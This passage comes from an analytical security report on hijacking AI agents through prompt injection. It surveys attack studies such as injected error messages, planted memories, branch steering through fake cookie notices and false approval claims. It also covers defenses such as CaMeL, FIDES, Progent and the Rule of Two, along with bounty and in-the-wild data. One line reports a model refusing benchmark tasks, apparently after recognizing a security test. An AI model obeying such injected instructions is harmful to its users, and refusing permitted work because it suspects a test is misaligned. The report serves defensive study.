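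These rates are not estimates for real companies, because two of the three documents in the agent's collection were malicious and the agent almost always retrieved them. Of the six defenses Leong tried on nine open models, only removing the tool that reads saved notes worked. It cut successful attacks to zero for eight of the nine models. In a separate test, models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI got around the tool's removal in 32.5–97.5% of runs by finding the malicious document again through the agent's document search. Removing functions from a library similarly fails to stop ROP because the attacker can find substitute code, but in Leong's tests the model found the substitute itself.

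Apart from that, a planted memory is more like a data-only attack than ROP, because it changes stored information that the agent later relies on. The attacker delayed mainly to wait for the user to reveal something worth stealing, but the delay also helps against some defenses. Das and colleagues point out that a saved instruction returns as part of the agent's own memory, so a filter that checks only tool results won't examine it again.

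Attackers can probably reuse the method against other assistants that can save notes, read outside content and send messages. The same email is less likely to work, because the researchers had to tune theirs to each type of memory.

### Where one step is enough

Attackers often don't need to combine several steps. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the attacker controlled software that a coding agent had to work with, such as another team's web service. When the agent called the service, it received an error message containing instructions presented as advice on fixing the problem. Across five models, the agent carried out the attacker's chosen action in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). The attack also succeeded in 61.3% of trials against OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% against Anthropic's Claude Code, both commercial products.

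Where the instructions appeared mattered more than their wording. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the same text in three places. The instructions worked 8.9% of the time in an ordinary project file, 35.6% in a log and 93.3% in an error message triggered by the agent's own action. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%.

This attacker must control or compromise software that the victim depends on, which takes more access than sending an email. With that access, a single message was usually enough for the attack to succeed. General warnings in the agent's instructions hardly helped. Explicit bans on certain operations blocked most attacks but also made the agent refuse a lot of legitimate work.

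Codex and Claude Code resisted several of the original messages, those that spelled out a suspicious command. When Fu and colleagues described the same action in more general terms, the attack regained much of its success. The attackers had to reword their message but did not need to chain several steps together. A search for better wording was also enough against most of the filters and trained models that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

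Attackers can therefore combine several steps against agents, but mostly they don't need to yet. EchoLeak is the clearest exception, and the defense that complicated it most was a rule outside the model that limited which addresses the browser could load images from. Attackers could not get past this rule with better wording, as they could with the classifier.

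## Controls enforced outside the model

Ordinary code enforced the browser rule that complicated EchoLeak. Researchers have built whole agents in which a model can propose an action, but similar code allows or blocks it.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides an agent's work between two language models and an interpreter, a conventional program that carries out their plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

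1. The planning model receives the user's request but nothing from the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message there.
2. The interpreter runs this program and makes the tool calls. It stores the channel's messages in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
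4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

A stranger might post an instruction to forward the company's files. Even if it fools the second model, that model has no tools, and the program has no step that forwards files. The stranger could instead post a false address for Bob, and the program would then send Bob's message to the wrong person. The labels exist for this case, since they let a policy block anything sent to an address that came from a channel where strangers can post.

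*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines the guarantee as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside content can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. The paper calls this control-flow integrity (CFI), after the defense for ordinary programs. One difference is that the original defense gets its graph from a program's code, while a language model writes a new CaMeL plan for each request and may write a bad one.

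### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Companies increasingly use teams, in which one agent delegates parts of a task to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a team can be hijacked even if every member runs CaMeL.

Their test system had a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. When the database contained an injection, the system also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinator and the database agent followed their plans exactly. But the coordinator included the summary, with the injection, in its written request to the messaging agent, which treated that request as coming from its user and planned accordingly.

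Jacobs and colleagues found the same kind of gap between CFI and Rust, where Rust code relies on a pointer that C code has corrupted. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that if agents can pass tool results on in their requests, any team of two or more with a tool that returns untrusted data can violate the guarantee.

The proposed defense, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. In 949 test cases per model, fixed attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that beat separate CaMeL agents exploited the gap between agents.

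### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also processed and produced nearly three times as much text, which makes the model cost more to use.

The loss can be much larger. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and measured how many ordinary tasks the teams completed with no attack present.

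| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks, because it refused the others, possibly after recognizing a security test.

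Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models handle the restrictions better. The table supports this, but the results from their other benchmark, on industrial maintenance, are less clear. There, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 8 percentage points but Fable 5's by about 20, close to the 25-point drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a CaMeL agent opens a file and finds that it needs a second one, it can open the second only if its plan provided for that step, whereas an ordinary agent can open it anyway. In some maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the coordinator's plan continued without adjusting for the different dates.

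Planning ahead is even harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model write branches for everything that might appear. Plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The adapted agent kept at most 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% when it had only one attempt.

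### FIDES and the Rule of Two

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planning model decide what to do after each step. FIDES labels data for integrity (whether an outsider could have written it) and confidentiality (who may read it). When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model may open the variable, but everything it does from then on counts as untrusted, and policies block actions such as making a payment.

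FIDES can also release a little information safely. For example, if the user wants meeting requests added to a calendar, a second model without tools can read an email and say whether it contains a request, answering only yes or no. An attacker can make that answer false but can hardly fit an instruction into it. Costa and colleagues didn't test this restriction on answers because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

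With GPT-4o, an undefended agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES carried out 21 without policy checks and none with them. The zero is partly due to the test setup, in which the researchers labeled as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack used. A company has to assign labels before it knows which fields an attack will use.

Policy checks alone also stopped every injection, so the benefit of hiding text in variables shows up in the share of ordinary tasks completed:

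| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Policy checks alone | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of the remaining loss is intentional, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names, and a better model helps with those. Using OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

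Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much simpler because it doesn't track data. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* adds that an agent that needs all three should work under human supervision.

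The rule would have prevented EchoLeak, since Copilot read strangers' email, had access to company files and could trigger requests to outside addresses. But Meta's own example of a useful agent, an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies, also has all three properties. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any combination of two "Safe", which goes too far. An agent that reads strangers' text and can edit a public website could still be tricked into defacing it, even without access to private data.

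### What the impossibility results prove

Three papers from 2026 argue that defenses inside or around the model can never be complete. The inseparability theorem by Pant and colleagues starts from a guessing game. Someone sees the numbers that represent a piece of text inside a model and has to guess whether it came from a trusted instruction or from untrusted content, each equally likely. Even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

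½(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If P(z) and Q(z) are the probabilities of seeing the representation z from a trusted and an untrusted source, then TV = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the two sources never produce the same representation.

The formula follows from the guesser's best strategy, naming whichever source makes z more likely. Each z adds ½ min(P(z), Q(z)) to the probability of error. Summed over all z, these minimums equal 1 − TV, the overlap between the distributions, so the total error is half the overlap. It is 50% when TV is 0, 5% when TV is 0.9, and zero only when TV is 1.

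Pant and colleagues compared single words and word fragments in published system prompts with those in 50,000 user messages and found a large overlap, 0.52 to 0.55 depending on how the model divides text. The best possible guess at whether one fragment came from a system prompt or a user would therefore be wrong 26–27% of the time. A whole paragraph in context gives far more clues, but the researchers assume that some overlap remains. Their measurements inside a small Llama model fit this assumption, but they use a different measure of distance, so they can't be used in the formula.

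The theorem combines this error with two other points. A model has to read untrusted text to be useful, so the text influences the part of the model that chooses actions. Training covers only finitely many examples, while an attacker can express the same content in unlimited ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that a model can't guarantee that its decisions about tools, refusals and memory depend only on what untrusted text means, and not on how it is encoded.

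An agent that obeyed every stranger's request, however it was encoded, would satisfy this property perfectly, so satisfying it is not the same as resisting hijacking. The argument about training also shows only that an agent that behaves well on tested examples may fail on untested ones, not that it must fail on some of them.

The theorem does not apply to systems that keep instructions and content apart by construction. These include external policy engines, such as the policy checks in CaMeL and FIDES, in which code outside the model decides which tool calls to allow. They also include models that attach an unforgeable mark of origin to each piece of text. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early attempt at such a model.

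*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower kind of defense, which rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. It proves that no such rewriter can leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly (continuity), and make every result safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score and is safe only if the score is below some threshold. Take a series of safe prompts that approach a prompt exactly at the threshold, which is therefore unsafe. The rewriter leaves all the safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the unsafe one unchanged.

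This result alone shows only that a borderline prompt survives. Bhatt and colleagues show that clearly unsafe prompts also survive if danger rises quickly enough beyond the threshold relative to how strongly the rewriter can correct it. The theorem does not cover training, checks on the model's output, human review or filters that simply block text. Most filters that companies use with agents block text, so the trilemma has little bearing on them.

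*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes an informal argument that also applies to controls outside the model. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the claim is true, but the same text is an attack if the claim is false. A rule must either ignore such claims, which blocks legitimate refunds, or accept them, which allows fraudulent ones. In the paper's tests on an email assistant, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, while attacks using software to tune false context of this kind succeeded 96.7% of the time.

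The argument holds only if the agent cannot check the claim. If the harness can look up the approval in the company's records, it can distinguish the true email from the false one. But many claims, such as a client's statement that a reply is urgent, have no such record.

### Why a nonzero error rate doesn't make attacks cheap

None of these results shows how much work an attack takes. A proof that the error rate is above zero doesn't distinguish a defense that is hard to break from one that is easy to break. A 56-bit canary has a nonzero error rate because one random guess in about 72 quadrillion is correct, but guessing it would take a lot of work. PaX's 16-bit address randomization also had a nonzero error rate, and an attack got past it in 216 seconds on average.

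The formula's error is also an average over typical text, but an attacker chooses the text. Pant and colleagues extend the bound to an attacker with a limited budget who tries to make untrusted text look trusted inside the model. They expect the error to approach 50% as the budget grows, but they don't prove this or estimate how much budget an attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues report a median of 13 to 46 queries before a successful attack, which is better evidence of the effort required than any of the theorems.

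An exemption from the theorem doesn't make attacks expensive either, as code reuse showed in the case of non-executable memory.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Most tests of external controls have used fixed attacks. Many filters and trained models also looked strong against fixed attacks until researchers attacked them adaptively. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and can loosen them as new information arrives. The attack targeted that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorized.

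The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and attempted eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings. The researchers repeated the experiment three times. Each attack success rate below is the share of user task and injection pairs in which the attack succeeded.

| Setting | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
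| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, but this may be due more to the attack than to Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording aimed at the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They wrote one attack by hand, whereas Nasr and colleagues had used software to improve theirs. The office tasks didn't test Progent, because the small model ignored the injections even without a defense.

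This is encouraging but weak evidence that external controls withstand adaptive attackers. The most informative attack would reach its goal using only tool calls the rules already allow, and Narisetty and colleagues plan to study it next.

With the standard attack present, Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the protected agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

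### What external controls leave open

Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker can do harm without adding a step to the agent's plan. Plans for using a computer often include a branch for closing cookie notices. The researchers put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and landed on a site the attacker controlled. This attack, which they call branch steering, closely resembles a data-only attack because false data selects a path the plan already allows.

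One extra check, comparing the screen with the web page's code, stopped the fake notice in one advertising format but not in another. A second check, asking another model to confirm each click, couldn't separate fake notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary work. An advertisement with specially altered pixels got past even the strictest version of this second check. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to clicks, because a click at given coordinates could do anything from closing a window to deleting a file. Plans with more branches let the agent complete more tasks, but they also give an attacker more paths to choose from.

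False content can do harm even if the agent takes no forbidden action. For example, a planted document can lead the agent to write a misleading summary that a person then acts on. CaMeL's stated goals exclude this problem. Costa and colleagues likewise didn't count attacks that changed only the agent's text output as successful injections.

Policies can also be wrong or incomplete. CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so it has no natural way to express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every security incident before finishing". It also detects a missing approval only when the plan reaches the step that needs it. Before anything runs, CaMeLoT translates the plan into a model of all its possible paths and checks every path against rules about the order of steps. This protection still depends on people writing the right rules and not leaving any out.

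The labels that policies rely on can be wrong too. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an agent treats all its user's input as trusted, even text the user pasted from a stranger. The deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge another group's finding that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though untrusted data indirectly influenced it.

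CaMeL asks the user for approval when a task requires the agent to act on a stranger's text. The attacker then has to deceive a person rather than get past a policy, and that person may soon approve requests out of habit. Stricter policies make this worse because they produce more requests, most of them for harmless actions. Filters with many false alarms wear out the people who review their alerts in much the same way. Narisetty and colleagues propose that tests of external controls count these requests along with successful attacks and completed tasks.

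## Where the comparison holds, where it fails and what to measure

Controls outside the model resemble non-executable memory in that an attacker may reach the goal without breaking the controls' rules. The comparison with memory exploits is weaker in other respects. The table compares the two fields on six points that affect how difficult an attack is.

| Point | Memory exploits | Agent hijacking |
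|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic or deterministic | Both kinds of defense exist | Both kinds exist, but most agents rely on the probabilistic kind |
| Dependence on a secret | Canaries, address randomization and memory tags need one | Few defenses need one |
| Price of a retry | Often a crash on the victim's machine | Often almost nothing |
| Feedback to the attacker | A crash or no crash, unless a flaw leaks more | Full replies when practicing, very little from a stranger's agent |
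| Speed of repair | Each user has to install the fix | The provider can often change every copy at once |
| Reuse across targets | Limited by software versions and random layouts | Wide, since many customers share one model, but their tools differ |

The probabilities in the two fields mean different things. An address with 16 random bits gives every attacker the same chance, one in 65,536 per guess. A filter's 1% miss rate applies only to the collection of injections it was tested on, and an attacker who finds a wording that the filter misses can reuse it.

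Few agent defenses depend on a secret, so a single leak rarely defeats them. But a developer can't replace a model's weaknesses as easily as a computer can pick a new canary each time a program starts. Salivio (2026), in *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks*, relayed a warning from the security company Check Point that early attacks on agents often tried to extract the agents' internal instructions. HackerOne (2026), which runs a platform where outside researchers report flaws to companies, saw valid reports of leaked instructions rise 557% in two years. Such a leak is less useful to an attacker than a leaked memory address. Knowing how a defense works helped attackers against MELON but not against the defensive prompts that Li and colleagues tested.

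Attackers can usually retry more easily against agents than against programs. A wrong guess at an address crashes a program, and the defender can notice the crash. An agent that ignores an injection carries on, so the user may never learn of the attack. Attackers can also put many injections on one page. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reported injections on live websites, and VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* mentions one page from that research with 24 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded in a single visit would be 21%.

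How much attackers learn from a failure depends on where they practice. The search program that Nasr and colleagues used got a score after every attempt, while someone who hides text on a web page may learn only whether the stolen data arrives. David C expects attackers to need practice and advises companies to log failed tool calls, which could reveal an attack before it works. This favors controls outside the model, because they can log the calls they block, whereas a model that quietly ignores an injection leaves much less evidence.

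An attacker can reuse a plan more easily than its exact wording. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Guan planted instructions in text that the agents read on GitHub, and all three leaked secret keys. The plan was the same each time, but Guan disguised the instructions differently for each agent.

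### The boundary that SQL had

David C argues in a post for the National Cyber Security Centre that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous, because it suggests that a similar fix is available. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, so it has no separate place for instructions. Developers try to separate instructions from data afterward with filters, training and special markers around outside content.

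The post recommends thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts they can fix a model, so advises them to limit what it can do. For example, while an agent processes a stranger's email, it should have only the privileges the developers would give that stranger. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

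Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults have since made the flaw rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add AI models to most of their software, with no equivalent of parameterized queries to end it.

The argument about SQL is sound, but the post also lists buffer overflows among the flaws that separating data from instructions can fix at the root. Its example, memory tagging, separates blocks of memory from one another, not data from instructions. Non-executable memory does separate data from instructions, and attackers still found a way around it. A hard boundary would therefore help protect agents but would not make them safe, because false content could still mislead them.

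Parameterized queries worked better because they remove the flaw wherever programmers use them, as Rust does for most memory errors. It also helps that a database can look up a name without interpreting it, whereas an agent has to interpret an email to summarize it.

### Repair from the center

In 2010, attackers mostly exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched, because unpatched copies of its software were still in use. Companies that run agents on their own servers can avoid this problem, since fixing an agent there leaves no old copies for attackers to exploit.

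But some customers install agent software themselves and may stay on an old version. According to The Next Web, none of the three companies in Guan's case published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier for tracking a flaw. Customers with older versions might therefore never learn they were exposed.

The kind of defense also affects how fast a provider can respond. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google controls its deterministic defenses through a central set of rules, which decide, for example, which tools an agent may use in sequence and which web addresses to remove. Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model, so it uses them against urgent threats. It then generates variations of each new attack, retrains its classifiers and Gemini on them, and compares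 results with and without the updated defense. Gavish doesn't say how long the rule changes or the retraining take.

Central control doesn't guarantee quick repair. Williams-King and colleagues point out that one simple, well-known phrase could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. OpenAI could have changed its models for everyone at any point, but it apparently lacked a good enough fix until it trained models to rank instructions.

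### How detection turns probability into cost

Providers can also watch for repeated attempts and ban the accounts responsible. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each try succeeds with chance p, is caught and ends the campaign with chance q, and otherwise changes nothing. Let S be the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. After a try that changes nothing, the attacker is back at the start, so

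S = p + (1 − p − q)S,

which gives

S = p/(p + q).

If p is 1% and q is 5%, the attacker succeeds about 17% of the time. With no detection, the chance of success approaches 100% as the attacker keeps trying.

| Chance of being caught on each try | Eventual success if p = 1% | Eventual success if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 5% | 17% | 2% |
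| 20% | 5% | 0.5% |

Without detection, a filter that cuts an attack's chance of success from 1% to 0.1% per attempt only means that a persistent attacker needs ten times as many attempts on average. If the provider also catches 5% of attempts, the same filter cuts the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught from 17% to 2%. At the same detection rate, the drop from 1.5% to 0.4% per attempt that Guo and colleagues measured would cut that chance from 23% to 7%.

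An attacker who gets caught may open another account and start again. If each try has probability p of succeeding and q of being caught, a success still takes 1/p tries on average, but the attacker also loses q/p campaigns. With p at 1% and q at 5%, that means 100 tries and five lost campaigns. If a try costs one cent and each campaign costs $50 to set up, a success costs $51 on average without detection and $301 with it. Setting up campaigns accounts for $300 of that $301, so an AI that makes each try cheaper hardly helps the attacker.

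The same arithmetic supports the PaX team's advice to combine address randomization with crash detection. If each crash had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance that the server would catch and stop the attacker, the attacker's chance of guessing a 16-bit address first would have been about 1.5%. Banning one account also avoids the problem that Shacham and colleagues saw in automatic shutdowns, although a false alarm could still lock out an innocent customer.

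Real attacks differ from the model. Attackers learn from failures, so p can rise. In some scenarios p seems to be close to zero, as in CAISI's tests. More importantly, q is zero while an attacker practices on a downloaded copy. Bans also don't stop an outsider who attacks through email or a web page, since the outsider needs no account with the provider.

Detection therefore works best against attackers who must practice on the provider's own service. But no major provider appears to publish how many such attempts it catches or how many accounts it closes because of them, so outsiders can't estimate q for any real agent.

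### What each outcome predicts

A durable cost increase and a shift to cheap composition attacks should lead to different results on at least some measures.

| Measure | If the cost increase lasts | If permitted steps make attacks cheap again | Reading so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per working hijack | Rises and stays high | Rises, then falls as attackers change method | No published series |
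| Time from a fix to the next break | Gets longer | Stays short | One interval, under two months |
| Bounties for hijacks | Rise toward those for phone exploits | Stay low | $100 to $30,000, which fits both |
| Share of successful attacks that need several steps | Rises, with each step hard to find | Rises, with each step easy to find | No published figures |
| Attacks in the wild | Mostly skilled groups with chosen targets | Many attackers using ready-made tools | Increasing but crude, which fits both |

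Google's comparison of two Gemini versions and Guo and colleagues' test with paid attackers came closest to measuring the cost per working hijack over time, but each covered only one change of model. System cards give success rates but not the cost of the attacks.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, found criminal tools that put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint gave no success rates and doubted that an agent would process the instructions in one sample PDF. A criminal might therefore pay for many months without hijacking an agent.

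In an April 2026 report on web injections, Google expected attacks to become cheaper as criminals use agents to automate their work, but it gave no figures either. If Google is right, costs could fall even without a new kind of attack. A falling cost per hijack would then show that the increase hadn't lasted, but not that composition attacks had reversed it.

### What companies pay for a hijack

Companies pay bug bounties to outside researchers who report flaws. For the hijacks that stole secret keys, Anthropic paid Guan $100 for a flaw it had rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. GitHub paid $500, and Google's payment is unknown.

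Other programs offer more. OpenAI's program for safety problems, which covers agent hijacking, pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Google pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws in its products, or $30,000 with bonuses, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. By comparison, ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that Google raised its top reward from $1 million to $1.5 million for an attack on the Titan M security chip that works without any action by the phone's user.

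That top reward is 50 times Google's maximum for an AI flaw, but the difference doesn't show that a hijack takes a fiftieth of the work. A bounty also reflects how much damage the company fears and whether it regards the problem as a security flaw. Accounts differ on whether Google's program covers prompt injection. TechRadar lists it among the flaws the program covers, while SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says it is out of scope. Gavish says Google rewards researchers for new attacks that use indirect injection. Most likely, Google pays for injections that harm a user's account or data but not for those that only change the model's answer.

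Average payments are less extreme than the maximums. Google's first live hacking event for AI, in Tokyo in April 2025, produced more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000 in rewards, or somewhat under $6,000 per report, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. A similar event for Google's cloud services paid about $12,300 per report. The AI event covered more than hijacking, so these figures suggest only that skilled researchers can earn comparable sums for finding flaws in AI and in other software.

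Bounty rules also affect which hijacks get counted. OpenAI (2026) accepts a hijack only if the researcher can reproduce it at least half the time. An injection that works once in ten attempts wouldn't qualify, but a criminal who sent it to 1,000 people could expect about 100 victims. If training made agents obey injections less consistently, qualifying reports could fall sharply while criminals still had attacks worth using.

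The number of reports is also hard to interpret. In its 2025 figures, HackerOne reported a 540% rise in valid prompt-injection reports and a 270% rise in the number of customer programs that covered AI. Reports per program therefore rose by about 70%. That increase may reflect hijacks becoming easier to find, more people looking for them, or both.

The growth may since have slowed. HackerOne's 2025 figures showed a 210% rise in AI reports of all kinds, according to SecurityBrief US, while the 2026 report shows a 222% rise over two years. If both count the same reports over matching periods, the total grew only about 4% in the second year. AI flaws may have become harder to find, or researchers may have already reported the easy ones and turned to other work.

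A standing offer would be more informative. A provider could promise a reward for hijacking a particular agent, without requiring the attack to work half the time, and raise the reward until somebody claimed it. The price would still depend on who took part, but repeating the offer for each new version would show whether skilled people demanded more to attack it.

### From a fix to the next break

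The clearest published interval comes from two flaws in ChatGPT. Researchers at the security company Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). In September, a Radware researcher reported ZombieAgent, another injection that could make ChatGPT leak data from Gmail and other connected services. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* that OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

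Less than two months passed between the first fix and the next break. One interval can't show a trend, and the same company found both flaws, so its researchers already knew the product well. A useful series of intervals would also record whether each new attack got around the previous fix or used an unrelated weakness, because only the first kind shows how long a fix lasts.

ShadowLeak took about seven weeks to fix and ZombieAgent roughly three months. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. HackerOne's average repair time for flaws of all kinds fell from 135 days to 62 over two years. ZombieAgent and EchoLeak therefore took longer to fix than the current average, even though the providers could make changes on their own servers. All three cases were prominent and may have been unusually difficult.

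Some flaws stayed open even longer. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reviews a series of agent attacks that the researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. Companies had fixed some of the flaws but left an "alarming number" unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Companies can repair agents centrally, but they don't always do so quickly.

### Injections on the open web

Web surveys give the most detailed view of injections outside the laboratory. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. Checking the matches confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Two search services for internet-connected machines supplied more, for a total of 15,387 injections.

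Website operators had written 78% of the injections, often to keep AI systems from copying their pages or to detect automated visitors, and most injections were not attempts at crime. The largest group was meant to make an AI produce nonsense. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a model's internal instructions, and another 157 were meant to make it run destructive commands. People copied one another heavily, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total.

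Khodayari and colleagues then tested injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. When the models received a page as plain text, smaller models had the highest compliance rate, at 8%. When the text kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Nobody had tuned these existing injections to the model, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

Google used a similar method on several versions of the same archive and found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most looked like pranks or experiments. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft attacks that researchers had published in 2025, even though they were available for free.

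Both surveys began with searches for familiar phrases, so they were most likely to find injections that filters already detect. They would probably miss injections that read like office notes, as many of those written by Nasr and colleagues did. Web archives also leave out private email and shared documents. The surveys are good evidence that crude injections are common, but they provide little evidence about skilled attackers.

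Security companies can see some private traffic. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of longer malicious texts, which are more typical of injections hidden in content, rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, when they approached 1% of the prompts the company observed. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text would produce the same share without any attacks, but false alarms alone could explain the rise only if the traffic or the filter had changed. Because these figures count detections, they don't show how often agents obeyed the malicious text.

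Some attackers now try to hijack agents for money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The Next Web describes a case in which attackers altered a purchasing agent's memory to list its approval limit as $500,000 per order instead of the real $10,000. The agent then approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. The article doesn't name the company, so this case is hard to check.

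Criminals haven't switched to hijacking agents on a large scale. Proofpoint thinks they have little reason to while deceiving people still works so well. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted that Proofpoint had not shown that the tools on sale were widely used. Criminals may be ignoring agents because hijacking them is hard or because phishing earns more for the same effort, so the small number of serious attacks doesn't show that agent defenses work.

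### Counting the steps in an attack

No provider appears to publish what share of successful hijacks need several steps. We can't estimate that share from published demonstrations, because researchers tend to publicize attacks that are new or impressive. The published attacks range from elaborate ones such as EchoLeak to very simple ones. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could fake a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks, including some that read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The assistant didn't check whether a person had clicked, so the attacker didn't need to deceive the model.

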